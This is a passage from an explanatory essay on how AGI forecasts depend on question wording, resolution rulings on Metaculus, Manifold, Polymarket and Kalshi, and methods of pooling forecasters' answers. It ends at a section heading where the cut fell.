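### The scenarios in later surveys

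LEAP's experts saw the three scenarios again between 9 February and 2 March 2026, in a survey about the economy. The median expert gave 20% to rapid progress, 50% to moderate and 24% to slow. The 20% for rapid progress and the previous summer's 23% measure different things, so the slightly lower figure doesn't show that expectations of rapid progress had fallen.

The February survey was a shortened version of a longer one, in which at least one item asked for the probability that a scenario would be the panel's most common choice. If the February question took the same form, it asked how likely a scenario was to win the vote, not what share of the vote it would get. A panelist confident that 30% will choose "slow", 45% "moderate" and 25% "rapid" should answer 25% if asked for the share choosing "rapid", but close to zero if asked for the probability that "rapid" will win.

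Another difference is that the 23% was a mean and the 20% a median. Among economists in the longer survey, the mean for the rapid scenario was 14% and the median 10%, so switching between mean and median can change a result by more than the apparent fall from 23% to 20%. Results also depend on who was sampled. The median economist in LEAP gave the rapid scenario 20%, twice the median in the longer survey, which had started four months earlier and recruited different people.

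Changes in opinion are easier to see when a question's wording stays the same. In April and May 2026, the institute repeated its question about the Technological Richter Scale, where level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The scale also starts much lower than the scenarios do, with an impact like that of a leading brand of windscreen wipers. The question is still broad and subjective, but because the same people answered it twice, the rise is reasonable evidence that they had come to expect more from AI.

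The same survey asked when the rapid scenario would arrive, instead of fixing the date at 2030. People who expect it in 2035 can say so, but they must still give one date for novels, research and plumbing. Respondents do give a probability for the survey's AGI question, but it is the probability of the panel's agreement rather than of AGI itself.

The institute also uses the scenarios as assumptions for other forecasts. In the February survey, it asked how fast the economy would grow under each one. In its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. In the next survey, described in its *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the institute asked about benefits such as longer lives under rapid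 progress.

The dispute about the 23% doesn't directly affect these conditional forecasts, because they don't depend on how likely the panel thinks each scenario is. But the answers do depend on how each respondent interprets "if progress is rapid". A respondent who assumes that every detail comes true is imagining robots that can repair plumbing anywhere in the world, while one who assumes only that "rapid" is the best match may be imagining highly capable software and clumsy robots, and could reasonably give a different figure for the risk.

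## Resolution criteria that change or get clarified after forecasting begins

LEAP's panelists gave their forecasts in 2025, but the panel won't decide what counts as "best matching" until it votes in December 2030. Most forecasting questions have more precise rules, but people still interpret those rules, and sometimes rewrite them, while forecasts are coming in. A question that stays open for decades can change meaning under the same title.

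### From draft to ruling

Suppose Metaculus hosts one part of the growth question on its own: "Will an AI able to do any desk job exist before 2036?" Before it opens, moderators can ask the author to rewrite it repeatedly without affecting anyone's forecast. According to *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful*, most vague submissions need substantial editing at this stage.

Later edits cause more trouble. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* strongly discourage changes after the opening date, and say that any changes staff do make are typically noted in the question text and comments. Staff may clarify an open question if it opened recently, if its criteria conflict, or if they can add missing detail without substantially changing its meaning. An administrator might see a ruling that "any desk job" includes running a company as added detail, but a forecaster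 who had been thinking of accountants would see it as a new question.

Commenters can also settle on an interpretation themselves. If several regular users agree that the AI only has to match an average employee, later readers may adopt that standard even though no administrator has endorsed it.

When the test or data source named in a question disappears, Metaculus replaces it by default with the nearest equivalent. The *Question Approval Checklist* explains that, unless the author stresses otherwise, staff assume the question is about the true answer and the source is only a way of finding it. This keeps questions resolvable, but it can leave forecasters who studied one source depending on another.

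Metaculus resolved its question about the silver medal of the discontinued Loebner Prize as ambiguous instead of rescuing it in this way. The weak AGI question avoided that outcome because it requires only a Turing test "of the type" that would win the medal. Since the contest no longer runs, someone will have to decide what counts as such a test.

The criteria can change as late as the resolution itself, when administrators apply them to events the question's author didn't foresee. Administrators can also reverse a resolution if they later find it was wrong.

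### Why the forecast history hides the change

Ana, who expects AI to take over office work quickly, gives the desk-job question 80%. In 2029 an administrator rules that running a company counts as a desk job, and she lowers her forecast to 60%. Her expectations about AI haven't changed, but the graph appears to show growing doubt because it plots both forecasts on one line under one title, while the ruling is noted in the text or the comments. The difference between the two forecasts doesn't measure a change of opinion, because they answer different questions.

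The community median may not jump on the day an edit clarifies a question's resolution criteria. It can still include forecasts from people who never saw the edit, so for a while it combines forecasts based on the old and new meanings.

Metaculus scores forecasts for the whole time they stand, and it applies the final ruling even to forecasts made before that ruling. Suppose that by 2036 AI can do every office job except running a company. Under Ana's original interpretation, her 80% would have scored about +68 on the baseline scale, where 50% scores 0. Under the administrator's interpretation, it scores −132, including for the years before the ruling. Metaculus is aware of this problem and often prefers to leave a flawed question unchanged and annul it later.

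### Edits to the Metaculus AGI questions

Both of Metaculus' well-known AGI questions have changed since they opened. Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) opened on 18 January 2020, and an early version used its list of tests to define "an artificial general intelligence". By March 2023, the list defined an "AI system" that Metaculus called only "weakly general".

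The new title didn't make the Turing test or the SAT any easier, so forecasters who follow the criteria had no reason to change their forecasts. Those who answer the title should have chosen an earlier date, because weak AGI should arrive before AGI. A jump in the median on the day of the change would be good evidence that people were forecasting the title.

The general question has had more substantial edits. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) opened on 23 August 2020, but three of its four tests refer to things that appeared later: the MMLU exams, introduced in a September 2020 paper, the APPS programming benchmark, from 2021, and a "circa-2021" model car kit. Longterm Wiki's *When Will the First General AI System Be Devised*, which preserves the criteria as they stood in February 2026, shows a link to an archived page from January 2025. Someone must have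 revised the text at least once after forecasting began, and probably several times.

Adding a programming benchmark matters because the question resolves only when a system passes every test, so another test can't make it easier. People who forecast in August 2020 could not have taken that benchmark into account. The archived link probably just replaced a dead one, which wouldn't affect the forecasts.

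The median for the general question was already April 2030 in early 2025, before it moved out to 2033 and back again. There is no sign that edits to the question caused these swings. But a chart running from 2020 to 2026 combines forecasts made under different versions of the question, so anyone using it to show how expectations of AGI have changed would first need the date and wording of every revision.

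### Clarification in the comments

Much of a question's meaning can depend on a comment thread, as it does in Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The market grew out of predictions that the AI researcher Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky made about AI winning gold by 2025, and it resolves yes if either of them acknowledges that an AI has succeeded. Its description quotes Christiano's original prediction, which covered the contests from 2022 to 2025. An undated update, citing Christiano, reduced these to 2023, 2024 and 2025. On 25 July 2024, the day Google DeepMind announced a silver-medal performance, another update changed "by 2025" in the title to "by the end of 2025".

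In early 2025, after OpenAI released o3-mini, one trader suggested testing it on the 2024 problems and resolving the market within days if it did well enough. Another replied that the AI had to exist before the contest, so only the 2025 olympiad could still count, and spent 10,000 units of Manifold's play money on "no". A third thought both had a point and bought "yes", which moved the price from 81% to 82%. Christiano then wrote that he would judge "based only on the 2025 IMO" and expected Yudkowsky to agree.

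His answer was consistent with the description, which already mentioned an AI "made before the IMO". But the description still listed 2024 as a qualifying year, so a newcomer who skipped the comments could easily have made the first trader's mistake.

An invented example shows what such an answer could be worth. Suppose a trader gave "yes" a 75% chance if only the 2025 contest counted and 90% if a new model's result on the 2024 problems would also do. If the trader thought the two readings equally likely, a fair price was

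0.5 × 75% + 0.5 × 90% = 82.5%.

Christiano's comment would lower the probability by 7.5 points, to 75%, without any news about AI. On a price chart, the drop would look the same as one caused by a disappointing benchmark result.

Traders have a reason not to ask a market's creator for clarification. In the discussion under Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, one trader points out that if the creator confirms your reading in public, someone else will probably trade on it first. Another prefers to bet on both the event and the chance of having read the question correctly. The people who have spotted an ambiguity may therefore be the least willing to mention it. Metaculus encourages people to raise problems earlier by requiring stronger evidence from anyone who first complains about the wording after a question has closed.

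The person who answers a forecaster's question about the resolution criteria may have no authority to settle it. On Metaculus, another user's reply isn't binding unless an administrator adopts it. On Manifold, the creator's reply is binding, but it may never be added to the description. One user warns in a Manifold discussion that creators' "corrections" in the comments can change the probability dramatically. By February 2025, the site had an AI tool that turned some of these comments into dated updates to the description. The tool was unreliable enough that someone opened a Manifold market called *What percentage of my comments to this market will became an update*.

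Many forecasters never see the discussion. The weak AGI question had 565 comments when its median stood at October 2027, and the general AGI question had 650 in February 2026. Few newcomers will read that many before entering a date, and people who forecast once and never return won't see later answers.

Ambiguity also affects who takes part. A commenter on *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* wanted to bet but refused because the rules relied on agreement among "industry experts", whom the commenter considered biased. The market price, then 29%, therefore left out that person's view of AI. In Manifold's *AGI When?*, people traded while the criteria were "still in draft form" and open to changes that would better match the spirit of the question. One trader asked why the forecast had moved from 2027 to 2029. Traders could have changed their minds about AI, the eventual wording,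 or both.

No controlled study seems to have measured how much clarifications in comment threads change forecasts. Comparing forecasts before and after a clarification doesn't isolate the clarification's effect, because the same news often prompts both the request for clarification and the change in the forecast, as o3-mini could have done in the olympiad market.

A better study would take perhaps 100 questions that someone had clarified in the comments and recruit forecasters who had never seen them. It would randomly assign the forecasters to see the original text alone, the original text with the comment thread, or the text with the clarification written into it. All would forecast on the same day, so news couldn't explain the differences. Comparing the first group with the third would show how much the clarification changes forecasts, and comparing the second with the third would show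 how much of that change is lost when the clarification stays in the comments. Asking forecasters how they would resolve a few borderline cases would also show how they had interpreted the question.

### Who makes the ruling

| Platform | Who clarifies the rules | Who decides the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Staff | Staff, or a named council for some important questions |
| Manifold | The market's creator | The creator, unless Manifold steps in |
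| Polymarket's international site | Polymarket | Token holders, if someone challenges the proposed outcome |
| Kalshi | Kalshi | Kalshi |

Metaculus rejects most questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve, which rules out a long investigation into whether an AI can do any desk job. It makes exceptions for important questions. For questions it expects to be among the most consequential 1%, it can appoint a Resolution Council, a person or group with authority to choose the outcome that best fits the criteria. A council makes an ambiguous result less likely, but forecasters then have to predict its members' judgment, and Metaculus may replace members who become unavailable.

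Manifold lets whoever wrote a question clarify or change its resolution criteria. Its founders, James, Stephen and Austin, presented this as an advantage over platforms that depend on objective criteria. Manifold's *Guidance for running a market* expects creators to clarify vague rules and replace rules that events have made useless, without exploiting technicalities. Manifold can cancel a market or overrule its creator. The Manifold market *When will the first general AI system be devised* can resolve in three ways: a demonstration, a credible statement by the developer, or a majority vote of the author and two AI experts whom the author chooses. Because the vote is an option, forecasters are partly predicting the author's opinion.

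On Polymarket's international site, anyone can propose an outcome by putting down a deposit, typically $750. The proposal becomes final if nobody challenges it within a set period, which *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) puts at between two hours and two days. A challenge can send the decision to holders of tokens in UMA, a separate blockchain project. They vote over two to four days, and those who vote against the eventual result lose some of their tokens.

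This penalty encourages voters to match the majority, which may not be the same as applying the rules correctly. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, describe a March 2025 market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. Voters settled it as "yes" although no qualifying deal existed. In a simulation based on past disputes, they found 24 markets in which a manipulator stood to gain more than the value of the tokens needed to control the vote. Finance Magnates' *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* reports complaints that large token holders can influence markets in which they have money at stake.

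Kalshi decides outcomes itself. Liu and colleagues consider this kind of system good at correcting both honest errors and manipulation, but staff have to attend to every market, and traders have to trust the company.

A Polymarket dispute shows how a vote can change what people are forecasting. Traders bet on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July 2025. He then appeared at a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. According to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*, the proposed "yes" became a final "no" after nine days of disputes. More than 57% of the market's $242 million in trading came in the last six days, after it should have settled. By then traders knew what he had worn and were betting on whether the people voting on the dispute would call it a suit.

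The other market asked whether the company Strategy would sell any bitcoin by 31 May 2026. It sold some in the last week of May and disclosed the sale on 1 June. The Defiant's *$85M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026) reports that "yes" traded at 12 cents during the dispute. The market settled as "no", and traders sued Polymarket. An AI company that built AGI in December and announced it in January would raise the same problem for a question with a year-end deadline that didn't say which date counted.

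Polymarket itself can also clarify a market's rules. Polymarket Guide explains that these clarifications appear as "Additional context" above the rules, where traders are much more likely to see them than in a comment thread. A clarification can decide the result. After Polymarket clarified a market about a conversation between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, dozens of UMA voters switched sides, the odds flipped and the market settled as "no". Polymarket Guide's *Polymarket Clarification* records complaints that traders know little about who writes these notes.

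### How often questions fail

| What researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Metaculus questions that ended without a usable answer | About 8% |
| Machine-written questions that an expert would annul | 3 of 100 |
| Machine-written questions that experts judged ambiguous or otherwise flawed | 12 of 149 (8%) |
| Polymarket events with a dispute by October 2025 | 558 of 140,582 (0.4%) |
| UMA votes that ended in "too early" | 1,792 of 3,323 (54%) |
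| UMA votes that ended in "unknown" | 68 of 3,323 (2%) |

The first three figures come from *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026). The team had AI agents write 1,499 questions due to resolve within three months, then paid an expert to check a random 100 of the results. Three needed annulling because the necessary data were missing, in one case because a US government shutdown had stopped their collection. Bosse and colleagues estimate the true annulment rate at 3.9%, but the uncertainty range of 1.1% to 8.4% includes Metaculus' 8%. The comparison is also uneven, because many Metaculus questions run for years, which leaves more time for something to go wrong.

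Experts disliked the wording of more questions than the later check would have annulled. This makes sense because an ambiguity causes trouble only if different readings would resolve the question differently. The phrase "any desk job" is harmless if AI stalls, or if it soon does everything a chief executive does. It matters if AI can replace accountants but not chief executives, which is fairly likely at some point before 2036.

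A low annulment rate can also mean that nobody noticed the problem. The AI agents that resolved the 1,499 questions annulled only five, and they missed two of the three sampled questions that the expert would have annulled. The rate also leaves out questions that staff clarified instead of annulling, since these resolve normally.

Annulments affect the meaning of a forecast even when they are rare, because Metaculus doesn't score annulled questions. Suppose a forecaster sees a 30% chance that the desk-job question resolves yes, a 50% chance that it resolves no, and a 20% chance that staff annul it because the best AI is a borderline case. The best answer is the chance of yes if the question resolves at all,

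0.30 / (0.30 + 0.50) = 37.5%.

A reader who takes this as the chance of a yes resolution by 2036 will overestimate it by a quarter.

The Polymarket figure comes from *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026). It understates the eventual rate because the total includes markets that were still open. However, in Liu and colleagues' records, more than half of the challenges that reached a vote arose because someone had proposed an outcome too soon, not because the question's meaning was disputed. The 2% that ended as "unknown" doesn't measure ambiguity, since voters usually choose a side, as they did when the suit market ended as "no".

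Wen and colleagues also tested whether language models could predict disputes from a market's rules. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They conclude that unclear wording is not decisive and that conflicting reports and changing events cause most disputes. That may be too strong, because a model can miss a gap in the rules, and a word like "suit" can seem clear until a borderline case comes up. The result does suggest that question writers can't rely on these models to predict disputes.

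None of these rates is specific to AI. Questions about AGI probably do worse than average, because they run for decades and depend on words whose meaning experts still dispute. Metaculus warns that good questions get harder to write the further into the future they extend.

### The case for clarifying

Reading a question too literally can produce absurd results. Metaculus gives the example of a question on whether a nuclear detonation will occur in a Japanese city by 2030. Read literally, it might already be true because of the 1945 bombings, but everyone understands that the author means a new detonation. Metaculus resolved a question about a Facebook feature as ambiguous because its author had overlooked that the feature already existed.

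Christiano's comment on the olympiad market similarly protected its purpose. An AI trained after a contest may have seen the problems and their solutions, so a high score wouldn't show that it could solve new ones. If the market had accepted any result on a past contest, it could have resolved yes because an AI had memorized the solutions.

Rigid rules can also make a question resolve no even when an AI has the ability being forecast. The IMO Grand Challenge, which inspired the bet, required developers to release their AI publicly before the contest. Yudkowsky called this a "foolish little real-world obstacle" that could prevent a yes even if the technical ability existed. A clarification removing such a requirement would have brought the question closer to what he wanted to know.

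People can intend different things by the same question. Christiano's prediction was about an AI built before the olympiad, while Yudkowsky stood by his as a prediction about whether the technical ability would exist by the end of 2025. An AI finished in November 2025 might have satisfied Yudkowsky's version and not Christiano's. The market put both predictions under one price and let either man settle it, so traders could not have used the original intent to determine which version they were forecasting.

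A sensible compromise is to use the author's intent to choose between readings that the text allows, but not to overrule clear text. This would let Metaculus ignore the bombings of 1945, but would stop an administrator from dropping the model car from the AGI criteria because it now seems irrelevant. The compromise works less well as more people take part, because strangers may disagree about what the author meant and even about whether the text is clear. A clarification can make the final ruling fairer, but it comes too late for forecasts already made, so someone comparing opinions in 2025 and 2029 still needs to know which wording each group of forecasters saw.

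## What averaging does to answers to bundled questions

The published figure depends on how the organiser combines the answers, even if the question's wording never changes and everyone reads it the same way. When a question has several parts, combining answers about the parts can give a different result from combining answers about the whole. Suppose three forecasters each estimate how likely the desk-job AI is to arrive before 2036, and how likely fast growth is if it does.

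| | AI arrives | Fast growth if it does | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Second forecaster | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Third forecaster | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Median | 50% | 50% | 9% |
| Mean | 50% | 50% | 14% |

Multiplying the two medians gives 25%, nearly three times the median answer for both, which is 9%. Multiplying the means also gives 25%, compared with a mean answer of 14%. Someone who wants to know what a typical member of the group thinks of the whole story should use the 9%, because the 25% is the view of a person who takes the middle position on each part. The third forecaster does so here, but a larger group might contain nobody who does. The same effect may help explain why the superforecasters' medians for Carlsmith's premises multiplied to a different figure from their median for the whole argument.

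For means, the size of the gap depends on how the answers vary together:

mean of the products = product of the means + covariance.

The covariance is negative here (0.143 = 0.25 − 0.107) because the person who thinks the AI is most likely to arrive also thinks it is least likely to speed up growth. If people who were optimistic about one part were also optimistic about the other, multiplying the means would give too low a figure.

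An organiser can make the means multiply correctly by weighting each person's answer about growth by their probability that the AI arrives. The first forecaster's 10% then counts nine times as much as the second's 90%. The weighted mean is 0.43/1.5, or 29%, and 0.50 × 0.29 gives the correct 14%. However, people who doubt the AI will arrive then have little influence on the estimate of its effects, even if they are the best economists in the group.

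### Means, medians and odds

The mean is the simplest kind of linear pooling, which can also give some forecasters more weight than others. In geometric pooling, the organiser converts each probability p into odds of p/(1 − p), multiplies the odds of all n forecasters, takes the nth root and converts the result back into a probability.

| Answers | Mean | Median | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|---|
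| 1%, 10%, 50% | 20.3% | 10% | 9.4% |
| 0.1%, 10%, 50% | 20.0% | 10% | 4.6% |

Lowering one answer from 1% to 0.1% halves the geometric pool but hardly changes the arithmetic mean. The geometric pool's sensitivity is useful if the organiser thinks the person had good reason to say one in a thousand, but it's a problem if the person typed a small number to mean "very unlikely".

Geometric pools of separate questions may not add up. Suppose one forecaster gives 80% to AGI before 2030, 10% to the 2030s and 10% to later, while another gives 10%, 10% and 80%. The geometric pools are 40% for AGI before 2030 and 10% for the 2030s, which sum to 50%, but the pool for AGI before 2040 is 60%. The arithmetic means are 45%, 10% and 55%, which do add up.

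Linear pooling can give different results depending on whether forecasters update on new information before or after their answers are pooled. If the desk-job AI arrived in time, Ana's probability for the whole growth question would rise to 12.5% and Ben's to 40%, for a mean of 26%. But an organiser who had already pooled their answers would have 10% for the whole question and 52.5% for the AI, which implies only 19% once the AI arrives. Geometric pooling avoids this discrepancy if forecasters give probabilities for every combination of events. According to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), no formula can pass both tests, though some statisticians reply that a pooled forecast isn't one person's belief and needn't behave like one.

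Linear pooling can also make events appear related when every forecaster considers them unrelated. Suppose an optimist gives 90% to the desk-job AI and 90% to cheap fusion power, a pessimist gives 10% to each, and both consider the two unrelated. The optimist's probability for both is 81% and the pessimist's is 1%, so the mean is 41%. Since the mean for the AI alone is 50%, the pooled figures imply an 82% chance of fusion if the AI arrives. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) lists this failure to preserve independence among the main arguments against linear pooling. The 82% makes some sense if the AI's arrival would show that the optimist is the better judge of technology, but it is not evidence that AI would help build a fusion plant.

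Answers about several events can help an organiser decide whom to trust. In an example from *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013), a man asks two professors whether Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California, and how likely it is that Nixon is an extraterrestrial. If one professor thinks this is a serious possibility, the man should also ignore that professor's view on New Jersey. But a linear pool with fixed weights gives the same New Jersey figure whatever the professors say about extraterrestrials. An organiser who has only a single answer to a bundled question can't make this check. Organisers can instead learn weights from past forecasts, as *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) does for language models, but nobody has a record of resolved questions about the arrival of AGI.

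### Majorities that contradict themselves

A median works much like a majority vote, since it is above 50% only if at least half the answers are above 50%. Majority votes can contradict each other when the questions are linked. The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI question resolves by a panel vote, and its definition sets both a performance threshold and a cost limit. In a hypothetical example, the panel has three members.

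| | Performs well enough | Cheap enough | AGI exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| First panelist | Yes | No | No |
| Second panelist | No | Yes | No |
| Third panelist | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. The institute asks about AGI as a whole, so the question would not resolve yes. If it asked about each condition separately and applied the definition itself, the same opinions would produce a yes. Longer lists of conditions make the conflict worse. With five conditions and five panelists who each reject a different one, every condition has 80% support, but nobody thinks AGI exists.

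Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule can always avoid such contradictions if it accepts every consistent set of opinions and treats all voters and all propositions alike. Averaging probabilities avoids them because the mean of consistent answers is also consistent. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* cites proofs from the early 1980s that linear pooling, or weighted averaging, is the only method that guarantees consistency while preserving unanimous answers and calculating each figure only from the answers to that question. *Consensus in Motion* (2025) adapts this kind of result to a much wider range of linked questions.

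### Two readings under one median

None of these rules helps if forecasters have answered different questions. Suppose 100 people forecast when "AGI" will arrive. Some take it to mean an AI that can do any desk job, and their dates are spread evenly from 2027 to 2033. The others think it must also do physical work, and their dates are spread evenly from 2040 to 2050.

| People with the desk-job reading | Median date | Mean date |
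|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2032 | 2036 |
| 55 | 2032 | 2037 |
| 45 | 2041 | 2038 |
| 40 | 2042 | 2039 |

When the desk-job readers fall from 55 to 45, the median moves by more than eight years, although nobody has changed their mind about AI. A news story about robots could cause this shift by attracting new forecasters to the platform. The mean moves much less, but it always falls between 2036 and 2039, years that nobody in the group gave.

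Real readings overlap more than these, so the jumps should usually be smaller. An organiser can check for this problem by asking people how they would resolve a borderline case and publishing a median for each reading. Comparing only the people who answered both times also helps, since it keeps newcomers from changing the mix. An organiser can also hold the mix constant, as AI Impacts does by weighting its two answer formats equally. This stops the headline date from drifting, but different weights would have given a different date.

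### Repairing inconsistent answers

If people answer several linked questions, an organiser can replace their answers with the closest consistent set. Daniel Osherson and Moshe Vardi proposed this method, and Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues made it fast enough for large panels in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*. In one of their examples, Chris gives one event a 95% chance, a second event 0%, and both happening 60%. The method minimises the sum of squared changes, so it raises the 0% to 30% and lowers the 60% to 30%.

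Repairing inconsistent answers reduces their total squared error whatever happens. If the first event happens and the second doesn't, Chris's total falls from 0.36 to 0.18. Individual answers can still get worse. Chris's original answer of 0% for the second event was exactly right, so changing it added error.

When there are several people, the result depends on whether their answers are repaired before or after averaging. Alice gives 20% to the second event and 10% to both, and Bob gives 10% to each. With Chris's original answers, the means are 10% for the second event and 27% for both, which is impossible. Repairing these means gives 18% for each. Repairing Chris's answers first and then averaging gives 20% for the second event and 17% for both.

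Predd and colleagues tested the method on five panels of 17 to 47 people, mostly students, basketball fans and Houston homeowners. Each person judged 34 events, 24 of which joined two simpler events with "and" or "or".

| Average squared error | Original answers | Simple means | Repaired pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices | 0.309 | 0.286 | 0.245 |
| Economic indicators | 0.243 | 0.207 | 0.200 |
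| First basketball game | 0.239 | 0.203 | 0.188 |
| Second basketball game | 0.228 | 0.196 | 0.191 |
| Housing and pollution | 0.318 | 0.234 | 0.220 |

The repaired pool's error was 3–14% lower than that of the simple means. The largest gain was for share prices, where the simple means had the largest error. Even there, the repaired forecasts were hardly better than answering 50% to every question, which would have scored 0.250. *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (Predd et al., 2008) presented the method as a way to let experts skip questions they don't feel able to answer, which simple averaging doesn't handle well.

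Karvetski and colleagues went further in 2013. In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, they repaired each person's answers and also gave less weight to people who had been less consistent. This improved accuracy by up to 30% over a simple mean. Collins, Mandel and colleagues, in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, reanalysed some of the data, in which 58 students judged sets of statements such as "Neil Armstrong was the first man to set foot on the moon", the same claim about Buzz Aldrin, and "either Armstrong or Aldrin was". One of their formulas gives each person a weight of

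e^(−βι),

where ι is the distance between the original and the repaired answers and β sets how harsh the penalty is. Chris's ι is 0.42. If β is 1, Chris counts about two-thirds as much as a perfectly consistent person, and if β is 10, less than a fiftieth as much. In the best case, weighting reduced the average absolute error by 21.4% in addition to any gain from the repair.

Weighting answers by consistency worked better when the related statements were far apart in the questionnaire. Collins and colleagues suggest that people who know the answer will be consistent wherever the statements appear, while people who are guessing forget what they said earlier. When the statements come one after another, guessers can be consistent too. A student's consistency on one topic was a poor guide to their accuracy on another.

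If this explanation is right, weighting should help less on questions about AGI, because nobody already knows the answers. Repair also needs at least two linked answers, so it can't correct a single figure for a bundled question. It wouldn't have changed Ana's or Ben's answers about the parts, which were already consistent, and it can't detect that two people mean different things by "AGI".

### Full distributions in staged risk models

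In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry for a contest run by the grantmaker Future Fund, Bates argued that single figures are misleading when people's estimates of each stage differ enormously. Bates combined people's estimates for stages like Carlsmith's into many synthetic forecasts. In about a third of them, the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI was below 1%, while in 8% it was above 35%. Their geometric pool, which Bates used as the headline figure, was 1.6%, and their mean was 9.65%.

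Multiplying uncertain probabilities can produce a gap between the median and the mean. Suppose a catastrophe requires two independent failures, and a modeller thinks each is equally likely to have a 20% or an 80% chance of happening. The four equally likely products are 4%, 16%, 16% and 64%. Their median is 16%, but their mean is 25%, the same result as using 50% for each failure.

When preventing a catastrophe requires two safeguards to both work, uncertainty about them raises the median risk instead of lowering it. With the same figures for the safeguards, the median chance that both work is 16%, so the median risk is 84%. Using 50% for each safeguard gives a risk of 75%, and the mean risk stays at 75% under uncertainty. Being less sure about the stages is therefore not in itself a reason to think the world is safer.

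In the forum discussion of *Dissolving AI Risk*, a critic argued that geometric pooling is reasonable for combining experts' opinions but wrong for deciding how to act on one's own uncertainty. Suppose a bet is equally likely to have a 1% or a 49% chance of winning, and a win pays $80 while a loss costs $20. The overall chance of winning is 25%, so the bet gains $5 on average. The geometric pool of 1% and 49% is 9%, and anyone who relied on it would refuse the bet.

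Bates replied that the distribution mattered more than the choice between the two summaries, and that acting on an average can be like buying trousers with 1.97 legs. A funder might well choose different projects for a world that is almost certainly safe than for one that is almost certainly doomed, even if it can't yet tell which world it is in.

The critic agreed that distributions can be useful but said that very different distributions can have the same overall risk. In a two-stage game, for example, someone picks an urn and then draws a ball from it, with a 10% overall chance of drawing a dangerous one.

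| First stage | Risk in the second stage | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| Two equally likely urns | 9.9% or 10.1% | 10% |
| Two equally likely urns | 1% or 19% | 10% |
| One urn with a 10% chance, another with a 90% chance | 99.1% or 0.1% | 10% |

In the last version of the game, someone could truthfully say they have a 90% chance of living in a world where the risk is only 0.1%, but the game is as dangerous as before. This weakens Bates's preferred conclusion, that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. Such a statement is useful only if the division into worlds separates what people can't control from what they can. A survey doesn't separate these; it records how much people disagree, and some of them may be wrong.

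Synthetic forecasts can also lose the links between one person's answers. If a modeller draws the answer for each stage at random from the three forecasters in this section's first table, one of the nine possible combinations pairs a 90% chance of the AI with a 90% chance of fast growth. That combination gives an 81% chance of both, though no real forecaster gave more than 25%. The mean of all nine combinations is 25%, compared with 14% for the real forecasters.

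### Dashboards with one date for AGI

Some websites combine forecasts across different AGI questions as well as across forecasters. In May 2026, a dashboard by Goodheart Labs combined forecasts from Metaculus, Manifold and Kalshi into a median date of 2031, with an 80% range from 2027 to 2043. Definitions on such platforms differ widely. Metaculus' general question requires a robot that can assemble a model car, while a Manifold question described in *Forecasting AGI* is about AI that can in theory perform any intellectual task a human can. Other markets are about what a company will announce.

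Averaging the probabilities from different questions gives the chance that one of them, picked at random, will have resolved yes. Metaculus' weak AGI question had about a 75% chance of resolving by November 2029, and the market on OpenAI announcing AGI showed a 44% chance of an announcement before 2030. Their mean is about 60%, but neither a system that passes the weak tests nor an announcement by OpenAI has that probability. The mean lies between the chance that both happen and the chance that at least one does.

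A combined date can still be useful to someone who isn't sure which definition matters and would weight the definitions about as the dashboard does. But it can't be read as the year by which AGI, under any one definition, is 50% likely to exist. The range is also hard to interpret, because part of its width comes from differences between the questions and would remain even if forecasters knew exactly when each would resolve.

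Combining models has similar effects. Epoch AI pooled five models of AI timelines and got a median of 2089. The model with half the weight had a median of 2052, and models with almost all the remaining weight had medians after 2100. No model had a median near 2089, and changing the weights could move the result by decades. Epoch AI listed the models and their weights beside the result, so readers can see how it was produced.

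Changes in a combined date are easier to interpret than the date itself, as long as the questions and their weights stay the same. But the set of questions changes when one resolves and closes. Suppose a dashboard averages three median dates, 2027, 2031 and 2035, and shows 2031. If an AI passes the first question's tests on schedule and the dashboard drops that question, the average moves two years later, to 2033, even though an AI has just met one of the definitions of AGI.

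## How far timeline estimates move with the question

Changing the question can move an AGI forecast by a few years or by most of a century, so averaging the dates from different questions can be misleading. The best evidence comes from surveys whose organisers randomly assigned different questions to people recruited from the same group. These respondents have similar backgrounds and have seen the same news, so a large gap between their answers almost certainly comes from the questions.

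### Every task and every occupation

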